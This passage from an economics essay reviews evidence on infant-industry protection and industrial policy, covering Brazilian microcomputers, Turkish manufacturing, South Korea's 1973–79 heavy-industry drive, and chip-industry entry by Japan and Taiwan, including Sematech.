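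Many engineers lost their jobs. Others became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies, which suggests that much of their experience in designing computers was wasted. Luzio and Greenstein did not track the engineers who left, so their figures omit any benefit to other industries. The manufacturers themselves failed Mill's test because they could not manage without protection. Buyers made no later savings to offset the earlier costs, so the policy could have passed Bastable's test only if the skills it created were very valuable elsewhere.

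### Did protected Turkish industries improve faster?

The Brazilian case shows that an industry can improve quickly without catching up. In a 1982 article on Turkey, summarised in a 2011 blog post, Anne Krueger and Baran Tuncer asked the less demanding question of whether costs had fallen faster in more protected industries than in less protected ones. They should have if learning justified protection, but faster falls would not be enough to justify it, because costs might have fallen without protection, or by too little to repay the early losses. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a saving ten years away is worth less than 40 per cent of its face value.

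Krueger and Tuncer used data from 1963 to 1976 on 92 firms and on broad industries in Turkish private manufacturing. For each, they calculated the growth of output per unit of input, counting labour, capital and materials. They compared this growth with two measures of effective protection and with domestic resource cost, the value of the home resources an industry uses to earn or save a dollar. They found no systematic tendency for more protected firms or industries to improve faster. New activities did no better or worse than the rest of their industry, and productivity in Turkish manufacturing as a whole grew more slowly than in the comparison countries.

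Krueger and Tuncer had reached this conclusion by looking at the figures, without a formal statistical test. Ann Harrison ran the tests in a 1994 comment, which the same blog summarises. In four of six cases, more protection was associated with faster productivity growth. For the industry-wide figures, the relationship was positive and statistically significant on two of the three measures of protection. It became stronger when she included state-owned plants, which played a large part in starting new industries.

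With so few industries, one or two could change the result. Rubber had the most protection and the fastest productivity growth, which raised the correlation. Petroleum had the highest protection on one measure, but its productivity growth was far worse than any other industry's. When Harrison divided private industries into protected and traditional groups, the difference in their average growth was significant only if she left out rubber, petroleum, and clothing and footwear.

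Harrison's results undermine the claim that the Turkish data show no benefit from protection, but they don't show that protection caused the faster growth. She noted that officials may have protected the most promising industries, and that productivity tends to rise whenever output grows quickly. Any gain seems to have been short-lived. Neither article compares the gains with what Turkish buyers paid, so the Turkish evidence is not enough to determine whether the policy passed Bastable's test.

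### Why protected industries stayed expensive

The best-documented reason Brazilian computers were expensive is the cost of parts. Content rules made manufacturers buy from domestic suppliers, whose transistors, capacitors and picture tubes cost two to five times the world price. If parts make up half the cost of a computer abroad and cost twice as much in Brazil, an equally efficient Brazilian assembler will have costs 50 per cent higher. The tariff on iron had held back American tinplate in the same way. Because parts cost so much more in Brazil, the price gap between Brazilian and foreign computers cannot show how much the computer makers had failed to learn.

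Brazilian firms also had little contact with foreign engineers. They could copy a finished machine, but copying does not teach tacit knowledge the way working with its designers does. This explanation is plausible, but the price data cannot separate the effect of shutting out foreign companies from that of the content rules, because both policies affected the same Brazilian firms. A comparison with mainframes, which foreign companies could make in Brazil, might help, but Luzio and Greenstein studied only microcomputers.

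Small markets are a convincing explanation in Chile, where about a dozen car firms shared a tiny market in the 1960s and none could produce cheaply. They are a weaker explanation in Brazil, which had a far larger economy, although its ten leading computer makers together made fewer than 200,000 sales a year. Exporting would have eased this problem, and East Asian governments made some of their support conditional on exports.

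Critics also argue that firms had no reason to improve because they expected protection to last. After Collor's election, the quality-adjusted price of Brazilian computers began to fall faster. In local currency, after inflation, the rate of decline rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent a quarter. In dollars it roughly tripled, to 15 per cent, but much of that came from changes in the exchange rate. Firms may also have cut prices because customers were waiting for imports. The threat of competition probably did make firms more efficient, though by less than the dollar figures suggest.

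Haphazard rates of protection suggest that governments were responding to lobbying and short-term emergencies instead of choosing industries in which firms could learn. This is good evidence that governments departed from the infant-industry argument, but it does not show how much growth their countries lost as a result.

### Debt or protection?

Dani Rodrik and other economists reply that import substitution did not end growth in Latin America. Growth collapsed after 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts and lenders stopped financing the whole region. Brazil and Mexico had grown fast behind high trade barriers for decades, so the barriers alone cannot explain why growth stopped suddenly. Turkey had a similar crisis earlier. *Development Policy in Turkey* (1994) describes how, after oil prices rose in 1973–74, the government borrowed heavily abroad instead of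 adjusting the economy, which led to a debt crisis in 1977, very high inflation and a fall in output.

The timing supports this reply, since growth stopped when foreign lending did, but protection had made the crises worse. Countries needed dollars to repay foreign loans, and protection had held back exports while making factories dependent on imported parts. When lending stopped, governments had to cut imports, which left factories short of materials. Weak exports also help to explain why recovery was so hard.

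The debt crisis also can't explain India's slow growth. The economy grew by only about 3.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1980, long before India's own payments crisis in 1991. But India also controlled investment within the country, so import barriers alone can't explain the slow growth either. The debt crisis doesn't explain the record of Brazil's computer makers well, since their output was soaring during the worst of the crisis and their prices were still well above American ones.

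If protection was the main obstacle to growth, growth should have improved once governments removed it. *The Trade Reform Wave of 1985-1995* (Irwin, 2022) describes how many developing countries abolished import quotas and overvalued currencies in that decade. Early studies found that more open economies did better. But *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth* (Irwin, 2020) recounts how Francisco Rodríguez and Rodrik criticised these studies' methods in 2000 and concluded that the link between trade policy and growth was "very much an open question". Many governments opened up during a crisis while also trying to control inflation and debt, so the effect of each reform is hard to isolate.

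Evidence from individual firms also suggests that opening to imports was not enough. Naudé's *Industrial Policy* (2010) cites a study of Brazil in which only firms that had government support to adjust and build their technical skills benefited from trade liberalisation.

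## South Korea's heavy-industry drive and the dispute over East Asia, 1961–1997

South Korea's government intervened heavily in industry in the 1970s, as Brazil's did, but it pushed its firms to sell abroad and let them import machinery and materials cheaply. Economists have argued for decades about whether these policies made the country rich. Most of the good evidence is recent and concerns one episode, the heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973–1979.

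General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961 and soon brought the banks under state control. According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025), his government at first offered all industries at least 38 export incentives on much the same terms, and freed exporters from most import restrictions. In January 1973 it began to favour particular industries instead.

### Why the government chose heavy industry

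The main reason for the heavy-industry drive was military. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to take primary responsibility for their own defence, and by early 1971 he had withdrawn a third of the American troops in South Korea. North Korea had spent the 1960s expanding its arms production, while the South had no arms industry. The South's early attempts to make weapons failed partly because the materials were poor, so officials decided to develop the materials and components first. They chose six industries: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Japan had promoted similar industries from 1958, and Korean planners borrowed parts of its plan.

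Park also had political reasons for the drive. In *Industrialization and the Big Push*, Choi and Shim (2026) point out that he had only narrowly won the 1971 election and suspended the constitution in October 1972, so he needed fast growth to justify his rule.

Foreign lenders did not expect the industries to succeed. In 1969 the World Bank helped block an early steel project, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The drive ended abruptly when Park was assassinated in 1979 and his successors began to liberalise the economy. It is easier to study than most industrial policies because American foreign policy and the assassination, rather than lobbying by the favoured industries, largely determined when it began and ended.

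### Cheap credit, duty-free inputs and export targets

Credit was the main tool. Subsidised loans made up half of all domestic credit, at interest rates about five percentage points below the usual ones. Firms could borrow abroad only with government approval, and state-controlled banks then guaranteed the loans. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, calculate that these foreign loans cost about 1 per cent a year after adjusting for American inflation. Unofficial lenders in Korea charged 30 to 40 per cent, when Korean inflation averaged 14.5 per cent. Firms in the chosen industries could also take a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit for buying machinery or an extra depreciation allowance.

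Lane found that tariffs and quotas on the targeted industries' products were lower on average than those on other manufactures, although some scholars describe the drive as protectionist. The government also exempted the targeted industries from, on average, about 80 per cent of the import duties on their inputs, whereas Brazil's content rules raised its computer makers' input costs. Lower duties on inputs raise effective protection, as in the earlier example of the radio assembler, so targeted firms may have had more shelter in the home market than the tariffs on their products suggest.

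The government measured the drive's success by exports. In his announcement of the drive, quoted in the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Industrial Policy: Did it work in Korea 50 years ago?*, Park set a target of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s. The government planned for heavy industry to supply half of all exports by 1980, and heavy industry's share had passed half by 1983.

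Export discipline means making state support depend on success in foreign markets. Its advocates think it solves two problems that import substitution left open. Officials can easily misjudge whether a protected firm is improving, and export sales give them better evidence because foreign customers will not pay extra for a Korean product to help Korea develop. Exporting also lets a firm build a plant of efficient size when the home market is too small to support one. Export sales are still an imperfect test, because a firm with enough subsidy can export at a loss.

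### What happened to the targeted industries

Lane digitised Korean manufacturing surveys for 1967 to 1986 and compared targeted industries with other manufacturing industries, using the equation

ln y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + Σ β(j) × Targeted(i) × Year(j) + ε(i,t)

where y is an outcome such as output in industry i and year t. Targeted is 1 for industries named in the drive's main laws and 0 for the rest, and Year is 1 in year j and 0 otherwise. The other terms work as in Juhász's equation for France. Each β(j) measures how far the gap between the two groups in year j differs from the gap in 1972.

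β is close to zero for the years before 1972, as it should be if the groups were on similar paths before the drive. The gap in output then widened throughout the drive. After 1979 it levelled off or narrowed a little, but it was still there in 1986.

The table shows the average effects after 1972. Lane's preferred method gives more weight to untargeted industries that resembled the targeted ones beforehand. He used 278 detailed industries from 1970 and 88 broader ones from 1967. The percentages for the broader industries come from applying his conversion formula to his estimates.

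| Outcome | Detailed industries | Broader industries |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% (could be zero) |
| Investment | +81% | +25% (could be zero) |
| Value added per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

The drive clearly raised output, but it is unclear by how much. Even for the detailed industries, the margin of error runs from about 60 to 230 per cent. A large rise in output is also unsurprising when a government lends so much so cheaply. The effects on prices and productivity are more informative, but they could also have causes other than learning. Cheap loans and duty-free materials lower a firm's costs directly, and workers produce more when they have more machinery.

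Total factor productivity takes the extra machinery into account. In the factory-level data, which begin only after the drive, targeted factories were 0 to 6 per cent more productive than others from 1980 to 1986. The difference is clear on three of Lane's five measures and close to zero on the other two. Lane also found that costs fell faster with accumulated production in targeted industries, and that factories seemed to benefit from the experience of others in their industry. The infant-industry argument depends on such learning effects, but Lane presents these results only as correlations.

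### Exports and downstream industries

Lane measured export success with an index of revealed comparative advantage, which divides a product's share of Korea's exports by its share of world exports. If ships make up 4 per cent of Korea's exports and 2 per cent of the world's, the index is 2. Any value above 1 counts as a comparative advantage. Before 1973 the targeted industries averaged 0.4, against 1.27 for other industries.

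The drive made a targeted product about 11 percentage points more likely to reach an index value above 1. Lane's headline estimate is that the index rose 13 per cent more for targeted products than for others. But another of his estimates, from a method suited to data in which many products have no exports, implies that the index for targeted products more than doubled relative to other products. The gains were largest after the drive ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the effect.

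Lane compared the same heavy-industry products across countries to test whether any country at Korea's stage of development would have moved into them. After 1972, Korea was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in these products than countries at similar levels of development. This makes a worldwide trend an unlikely explanation, although something else peculiar to Korean heavy industry could still have contributed.

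Industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew. Among untargeted industries, each extra percentage point of inputs from targeted industries was associated with about 4.4 per cent more value added and 0.5 per cent lower prices. The price result is less convincing because these industries' prices had already started converging with those of other industries before 1973. The published study finds no clear effect on suppliers to the targeted industries, although in an earlier summary, VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017), Lane reported that they had lost output to duty-free imports.

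### What the comparison leaves out

The drive was clearly effective by the standard of Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, since it moved output and exports in the intended direction. The targeted industries kept exporting after the government withdrew most of their privileges, which is good evidence that many of them passed Mill's test. This does not establish whether the country gained, and Lane says he did not measure the drive's costs or its effect on national welfare.

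The design could not have settled that question anyway. Any higher taxes or inflation caused by the drive would have hit all industries, so δ(t) removes their effect. The untargeted industries are also an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the drive, because they might have grown faster if they had received the same loans. Investment in them did not fall, however, so the targeted industries' lead did not come from the untargeted ones shrinking.

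Lane's comparison also measures the combined effect of all the drive's policies, so it can't separate the effect of money from that of foreign know-how. Economists needed records of individual firms to do that.

### Buying foreign know-how

Korean firms had to file their contracts for foreign technology with the government. Choi and Shim collected 1,634 of them, signed by 587 firms between 1970 and 1982. Heavy industry accounted for 85 per cent. Japanese companies sold the technology in 57 per cent of cases and American companies in 21 per cent.

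About 95 per cent of the contracts covered blueprints or training, and the rest were plain licences. The seller had to ensure that the Korean firm could make a particular product, at an agreed quality, by an agreed date. Foreign engineers came to train workers and help set up production lines. The contracts supplied tacit as well as codified knowledge, much as Meiji Japan had hired instructors as well as buying machines. Firms with government-backed foreign credit signed about half of the contracts made during the drive, though most of the heavy-industry firms that bought technology never received such credit.

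Firms that buy technology are probably better managed than firms that don't, so comparing the two would exaggerate the benefits of buying it. Choi and Shim instead looked for firms that had signed a contract and received government approval, but whose foreign partner then canceled. The partner might have gone bankrupt, changed its management or suddenly demanded new terms. They matched 38 of these firms with similar firms in the same region and industry whose contracts went ahead.

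The two groups had been growing at similar rates beforehand. Seven years after the contract, the firms that got the technology had 61 per cent higher sales than the others, and their productivity, measured from revenue, was 101 per cent higher. Together, these figures imply that they used less labour, capital and materials than the comparison group, which is odd for firms starting mass production. The study covers only 38 cancelled contracts, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. It is still strong evidence that foreign know-how itself mattered, especially since firms with cancelled contracts did not lose government support.

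### Spillovers and the big push

Firms that never bought technology also gained when their neighbours did. Choi and Shim showed this using the chaebol, large family-run business groups with firms in several regions. Samsung, for example, had electronics firms in Suwon and in Ulsan, 283 kilometres away. If its Suwon firms were buying technology, its Ulsan firms probably were too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Ulsan. The researchers could therefore use the Suwon purchases to predict how much technology was arriving in Ulsan, and then see how other electronics firms there fared.

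If the share of local firms in the same industry that had bought technology rose by one percentage point, this raised other firms' sales by about 2.7 per cent. It also raised firms' chance of signing a new contract in a given year by 0.85 percentage points, compared with a usual chance of about 6 per cent. This combination of spillovers and coordination failure could justify a subsidy.

In Choi and Shim's model, a firm's productivity is

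z = η^T × exp(δλ) × φ

where T is 1 if the firm has bought foreign technology and 0 if not, λ is the share of local firms in its industry that had done so in the previous four-year period, and φ is everything else about the firm. They set η at 1.25 and δ at 0.68. Buying technology therefore raises a firm's productivity by 25 per cent, far less than the revenue-based estimate. A rise in the local share from 10 to 30 per cent adds about 15 per cent to the productivity of every firm in the industry there.

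Higher productivity makes goods cheaper, including the goods a firm needs to install new technology, so more firms install it in the next period. If this effect is moderately strong, the economy has a tipping point. The share of firms with modern technology settles at a low level if the economy starts below that point and rises to a high level if it starts above. A temporary subsidy that takes the economy past the tipping point can then have a permanent effect. Economists call this a big push. If cheaper goods have a very weak or very strong effect on adoption, the share ends up the same with or without the subsidy.

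Choi and Shim calculate that Korea was in the middle range. The technology subsidies cost about 0.6 per cent of GDP, and without them heavy industry's long-run share of GDP would have been 27 per cent lower. The subsidies raised national welfare, measured by consumption, by 14.6 per cent, although some regions lost slightly.

The model also allows a rough comparison with import substitution. Korean tariffs fell by 40 per cent between 1972 and 1980. If they had stayed at their 1972 level, the subsidies would have had about 5 per cent less effect, and if foreign demand had not grown, about 15 per cent less. Choi and Shim conclude that protection on the Latin American model would have weakened the drive. The results support this conclusion, but the 5 per cent loss from higher tariffs is small, so in this model tariffs alone cannot explain why Korea did better than Brazil.

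Buying know-how also becomes less useful as a country catches up. *From adoption to innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2022) finds that Korean firms gained less from foreign technology as the technology gap narrowed, and that sellers charged more because they now saw the buyers as competitors. Korea later shifted its subsidies towards its own research.

### Thirty years after the loans

Choi and Levchenko collected data on 369 government-approved foreign loans to manufacturers from 1973 to 1979. The loans totalled 17 per cent of Korea's 1972 GDP, but only about 9 per cent of firms received any. The researchers wanted to know whether the recipients were still doing better decades later.

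Officials may have lent to firms with unusually good or bad prospects. But the government concentrated the drive in nine south-eastern areas, so Choi and Levchenko could get round this by comparing the gap in growth between targeted and other industries there with the same gap elsewhere. This removes any advantage shared by all firms in an area, such as a nearby port, or by all firms in an industry. They included only firms that existed before the drive, so promising newcomers moving to the south-east could not distort the result.

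Doubling a firm's credit raised its sales growth by 5.5 percentage points over the nine years around the drive, and by a further 8.3 points between the early 1980s and the late 2000s. The later gain averaged only about 0.3 points a year, but it came long after firms had repaid the loans. Subsidised firms were no more productive than others at first, but later became more productive. Their profit margins did not rise relative to other firms', so market power is unlikely to explain these gains.

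The statistical evidence for the headline estimate is weaker than it first appears. Location and industry predict credit only loosely, with a test statistic just under the usual minimum of 10. A method that allows for this gives a long-run effect of between 4 and 15 points. Choi and Levchenko also found no sign that credit predicted growth before 1973, but the margin of error is so wide that this check could hardly have revealed a problem.

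### Was the drive worth its cost?

To estimate the benefit to the country, Choi and Levchenko built a model in which firms learn by doing but cannot borrow enough to expand. Subsidies let them produce more in the first period, which makes them more productive in the second. The strength of learning is

ξ = (long-run effect of credit / short-run effect of credit) / σ

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products. The ratio of the two effects is about 1.43, and with σ at 3 this gives a ξ of 0.48. A firm that produced twice as much in the 1970s would then be about 39 per cent more productive later. On this basis, Korean welfare would have been 3 to 4 per cent lower without the drive, even after counting the full cost of the subsidies.

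The result depends heavily on σ. Choi and Shim use a value of 5, which would cut the gain from doubling output to about 22 per cent. The estimated benefit would probably shrink too, because most of it comes from learning. The model also assumes that no firm could borrow enough to expand as much as it wanted, which is reasonable for Korea in the 1970s but makes the policy look better.

The two welfare estimates, 3 to 4 per cent and 14.6 per cent, cover overlapping parts of the drive. They differ mainly because one model has learning within firms and the other has local spillovers and a tipping point. Both suggest that the drive passed Bastable's test, but they are calculated from models, whereas the growth of firms' sales is measured.

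There is also direct evidence of waste. *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, by Kim, Lee and Shin, found that productivity grew faster in the targeted industries and regions, but Choi and Levchenko note that it also found worsening misallocation, with too much capital and labour going to less productive factories. Choi and Levchenko's model allows for this because it includes the actual firms that got loans and those that did not, but it leaves out some other possible costs. In 1981 the central bank had to set up a fund to rescue some of the subsidised firms, and critics have argued that decades of directed lending encouraged the heavy borrowing that brought down several chaebol in the 1997 financial crisis.

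VoxDev has also published research on the three largest firms in each Korean industry. These firms were 2.3 times as productive as their rivals in 1972 and 8.8 times as productive by 2011, although most of their preferential treatment had disappeared by the 1990s. The researchers conclude that the firms grew large because of their productivity rather than subsidies. But if Choi and Levchenko are right, early subsidies were one cause of that later productivity, so the two explanations are compatible.

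### The East Asian miracle debate

The older dispute covers Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong as well as Korea. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that the Korean state succeeded because it disciplined the firms it helped. It gave subsidies in return for results, especially exports, and withdrew support from firms that performed badly. Robert Wade made a related argument in *Governing the Market* (1990), mainly about Taiwan, where the state guided investment into new industries.

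The World Bank's 1993 report *The East Asian Miracle* gave most of the credit to education, high saving and stable public finances. It found export promotion useful but concluded that promoting particular industries had generally not worked. Marcus Noland and Howard Pack were also sceptical of targeting particular industries. Pack found that the industries Korea and Japan favoured had few links with the rest of the economy, which left little scope for spillovers. Arvind Panagariya puts more weight on openness to trade, and Korea's exports did take off in the 1960s, before the government began to favour heavy industry.

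Paul Krugman argued in a 1994 article that East Asian economies had grown mainly by adding workers, schooling and machines, so their growth was no miracle and would have to slow down. His argument relied on growth accounting. Suppose output grows by 9 per cent a year, capital by 12 per cent and labour by 4 per cent, and capital earns 40 per cent of national income. The added inputs account for 7.2 percentage points of growth (0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4), which leaves only 1.8 points for productivity.

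The newer studies most clearly contradict the claim that targeting had no effect on which industries grew. They also weaken Pack's argument about links, because Lane found that the targeted industries' customers gained. Much of the older evidence against targeting came from the kind of cross-industry comparison that Juhász, Lane and Rodrik showed to be unreliable.

The studies by Lane and by Choi and Levchenko provide almost no evidence on whether education, stable finances or openness mattered more than the drive. Those advantages helped all industries, so both studies' methods remove most of their effect. The drive may have changed what Korea produced while broader policies accounted for most of its growth. The drive also relied on openness, because the targeted firms needed foreign loans, engineers, materials and customers.

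Krugman's argument fits the early years of the drive quite well. In logarithms, employment in Lane's targeted industries rose about two-thirds as much as value added, and some of the rest must have come from extra machinery. The productivity gains that Choi and Levchenko found came later, so growth accounts that stop around 1990 would miss many of them. Growth from added inputs also does not show that policy was unimportant, since directing credit to heavy industry was a way of adding capital there.

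Amsden's claim about discipline remains largely untested because none of these studies compares firms that had to meet export targets with similar firms that received unconditional support. Choi and Levchenko found no clear effect of subsidised credit on firms' exports in the first decade, only in the long run, which fits the claim poorly. If officials had quickly cut off firms that failed to export, the effect would probably have appeared sooner. But new steelworks and shipyards take years to become competitive, and a government that insisted on immediate exports might have closed them too early.

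## How Japan and Taiwan entered the chip industry, 1975–2020

South Korea's planners mostly chose industries such as steel and shipbuilding, where technology changed slowly. Chips are harder for a late starter because the leaders replace their products every few years, but Japanese and Taiwanese firms caught up. According to the Cato Institute, American companies that made memory chips for sale supplied their whole home market in 1975 but only 5 per cent of it by 1986. Japanese firms had taken most of the rest. Taiwan later became the main manufacturer for companies that design chips but have no factories.

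### How chips are made

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying a circuit of tiny switches called transistors. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software. A factory, called a fab, then builds many copies of it on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. Machines use light to print a pattern on the wafer, chemicals etch it, and the fab repeats this for each layer of the circuit. Workers test the wafer, cut it into separate chips and package each one in a case with electrical connections. Making the circuit's lines 30 per cent narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in the same area (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*).

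Yield is the share of chips that work. It depends on getting temperature, timing, vibration and dust levels right, which engineers do largely by trial and error. When a fab starts making a new chip, often 95 per cent of the output is useless, according to *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986). Suppose a wafer costs $1,000 to process and has room for 200 chips. At a yield of 5 per cent, ten chips work and each costs $100. At 50 per cent, each costs $10. A firm with more experience can therefore have far lower costs than a newcomer with the same machines.

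*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* shows that yields rise because firms work deliberately to improve them, not automatically as output grows. It also shows that firms lose some of what they have learned when they move a new process to another site. A protected market gives engineers more wafers to learn from, but the firm still has to pay for experiments to improve yields.

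### How Japan got the technology

American firms learned to mass-produce chips largely by selling them to the US armed forces, which bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits, the usual kind of chip, in 1965. According to Employ America, a research group, the Pentagon insisted that at least two firms make any chip it bought. It also required Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, to publish technical details and license its technology widely. American antitrust policy also pushed firms to share their technology and, as Goldberg and colleagues note, helped to make it available to foreigners.

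Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which Japanese firms could buy foreign licences. It guaranteed payment to American sellers who knew little about the buyers, and in 40 per cent of cases it forced changes to the contract in the Japanese firm's favour. Japan also stopped major American chipmakers from investing directly in the country. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that they sold licences instead. Protection therefore encouraged knowledge transfer, because restricting access to the Japanese market made American firms more willing to sell their know-how.

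From 1976 to 1980, Japan's government supported a joint research project in which competing firms developed methods for making much denser chips. NTT, the state-owned telephone company, also gave Japanese manufacturers designs and production methods for two later generations of memory chip at little cost. Observers in both countries thought the joint project had greatly improved Japanese technology, and one specialist wrote that Japan could not have caught up so fast without NTT's help.

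Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms did not start with lower costs than other firms or learn faster from experience. The research may still have helped Japanese firms bring new chips to market sooner, which a comparison of costs would not show.

### Did a closed home market make Japan competitive?

By the late 1970s American firms were complaining that Japan kept their chips out even without formal tariffs or quotas. The large Japanese electronics companies both made and bought chips, and the Americans accused them of buying from one another with official encouragement. Estimated market shares fit this accusation. American firms had 88 per cent of their home market and 72 per cent of sales in third countries, but only 13 per cent in Japan. Memory chips from different makers were almost interchangeable and cost little to ship, so quality or shipping costs are unlikely to explain the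 gap.

Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated the market for the 16K memory chip, which stored about 16,000 bits of data and was the first chip Japan exported on a large scale. In their model, each firm chooses its capacity K at the start, and its output of working chips at time t is

x(t) = K^(1+θ) × t^θ

where θ measures how strongly yield improves with experience. They set θ at about 0.39, so a firm with twice the capacity makes 2.6 times as many working chips, and each costs about 24 per cent less. Guaranteed sales at home can therefore lower a firm's costs enough for it to win customers abroad.

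Baldwin and Krugman fitted the model to actual prices and sales from 1978 to 1983, using six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. The model treats the United States and third countries as one market. They estimated that Japanese costs were about 6 per cent above American costs for the same output. To reproduce the low American share of the Japanese market, they had to assume a hidden barrier equal to a 26 per cent tariff. They then removed the barrier from the model.

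| | Japanese market closed | Japanese market open |
|---|---|---|
| American firms | 6 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 |
| Average price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 |
| Average price elsewhere | $1.47 | $1.30 |
| Japan's total gain from the chip (open market = 100) | 95 | 100 |
| Other countries' total gain (open market = 100) | 90 | 100 |

If Japan's market had been open, Japanese firms would have sold less at home, which would have raised their costs and reduced their sales further, until none could make a profit. In the model, protection made Japan's entry possible, but it also raised prices for Japanese buyers, and the firms earned no profits to offset that loss. The policy therefore failed Bastable's test on this one chip, although the Japanese industry passed Mill's by becoming a successful exporter. In a second simulation, both countries blocked imports, and both were worse off because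 their firms were smaller and had higher costs.

Baldwin and Krugman warn that these results are preliminary. The finding that Japan lost depends partly on their assumption that firms in the actual market made no profit, which makes any rise in prices a loss to the country. The finding that no Japanese firm would have entered depends on large firms having a big cost advantage. With such an advantage, normal competition would have left room for only about two firms, so they had to assume that firms competed unusually gently. Some Japanese firms might have survived in an open market if size mattered less than Baldwin and Krugman assumed, or if those firms could learn from American production, which the model rules out.

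The model also leaves out any benefit to later products, and Japan went on to dominate the next generation, the 64K chip. Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience with one generation of memory chip lowered costs in the next, and found a meaningful effect in only two of seven cases. For the step from 16K to 64K, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Seven new firms entered the market then and five left, so experience with the older chip was not essential. Making the 16K chip may have helped Japan later, but these data don't show that it did.

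### The 1986 trade agreement

After American chipmakers persuaded their government to act, Japan agreed in 1986 to stop dumping chips, or selling them at unfairly low prices, in any country. It also agreed to help foreign firms win 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* recounts that the dumping rules made some chips so expensive that American computer makers forced Washington to drop the rules in 1991.

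The rules set a minimum price, which makes little sense in an industry with a steep learning curve. In the earlier example, the first chips cost $100 each and later ones $10. A firm may sensibly sell the first ones at a loss, because it learns by making them how to make the rest. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the minimum price harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. It guaranteed unusually high profits on memory chips, about 90 per cent of which came from Japanese firms. The minimum also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign rivals.

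Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement affected two generations of chip about as much as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese producers' costs would have. The producers' profits could still have risen, because the Japanese government was pressing them to produce less. When all the main suppliers cut output together, as in a cartel, they can gain more from the higher price than they lose in sales.

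### Sematech

The other American response partly imitated Japan's joint research. In 1987 fourteen American companies founded Sematech, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the Defense Department. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, up to $15 million, and lent engineers to its laboratory in Texas for 6 to 30 months. Only American-owned firms could join. Sematech at first worked mainly on manufacturing methods, but by 1991 more than half of its budget went to projects with suppliers of chip-making equipment.

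Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research spending of Sematech members with that of other American chip firms. They estimate that Sematech cut its members' combined research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because members shared results instead of repeating one another's work. They argue that these savings do not justify a subsidy, since firms gain from them directly.

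Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, re-examined the data and found serious errors. The published article had swapped two sets of results and misstated one key figure by a factor of 100, and 12 of the 71 firms in the sample were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Most of Flamm and Wang's own estimates also suggest that members spent less on research, but the margins of error are too wide to establish how much less. They add that a fall in spending would not settle whether the subsidy was justified. For example, firms that share the cost of early research may be able to afford later projects they would otherwise have dropped.

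After federal funding ended in 1996, Sematech's members contributed more than before. This suggests that they found the research worth paying for, but also that they may not have needed public money. American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, and many in the industry give Sematech some of the credit. Employ America also points to other causes, including new types of chip developed by American firms and Korean competition with Japan in memory chips.

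### Taiwan's public laboratory

Unlike Japan, which had large electronics companies that could build fabs, Taiwan had mostly small firms, so its government took the early risks. It founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 and added an electronics laboratory, later known as ERSO, the following year. In 1976 ITRI licensed a chip-making process from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn how to run it. The engineers then operated a pilot factory in Taiwan. Like the Korean technology contracts of the same decade, the licence provided tacit knowledge as well as documents.

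ERSO then learned to design chips and make masks, the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern. It passed this knowledge to private industry by licensing it and setting up companies, starting with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980. Phenomenal World's *The Eurochip* (2023) describes how UMC helped bring engineers and firms back from Silicon Valley. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) followed in 1987, with investment and technology from the Dutch company Philips.

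TSMC was set up to make chips only to other companies' designs, a business known as a foundry. Most chip companies at the time designed and manufactured their own products. A foundry spares a design company from building its own fab, which costs about $2 billion by Goldberg and colleagues' estimate and far more for the most advanced chips. The foundry can gain experience faster by combining orders from many customers. Design companies without fabs, called fabless firms, now make up about 90 per cent of all chip companies, and Taiwan produces about 59 per cent of the wafers that chip companies order from outside manufacturers.

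Tariffs had little to do with the growth of Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC depended on foreign customers, and a tax on imported chips does not help a foundry win them. The Taiwanese government offered cheap loans, tax breaks, faster write-offs for research equipment and low-cost land in an industrial park. It spent heavily to create the industry but did not rely on making local buyers pay more for chips.

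No close comparison shows what would have happened without ITRI, but private Taiwanese firms were too small to build a pilot factory, so they would probably have entered much later, if at all. The state's role then shrank as the industry matured. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that from 2004 to 2019, after accounting for wages, quality and experience, foundries in Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore, Europe and the United States had costs 4 to 7 per cent lower than Taiwan's. They interpret this difference as production subsidies, which would mean that Taiwan kept its lead with less of this support than its rivals. But the estimates would also include the effects of anything else the model omits, and an OECD study found that Taiwanese chip firms still received substantial support of other kinds.

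### Europe's ESPRIT programme

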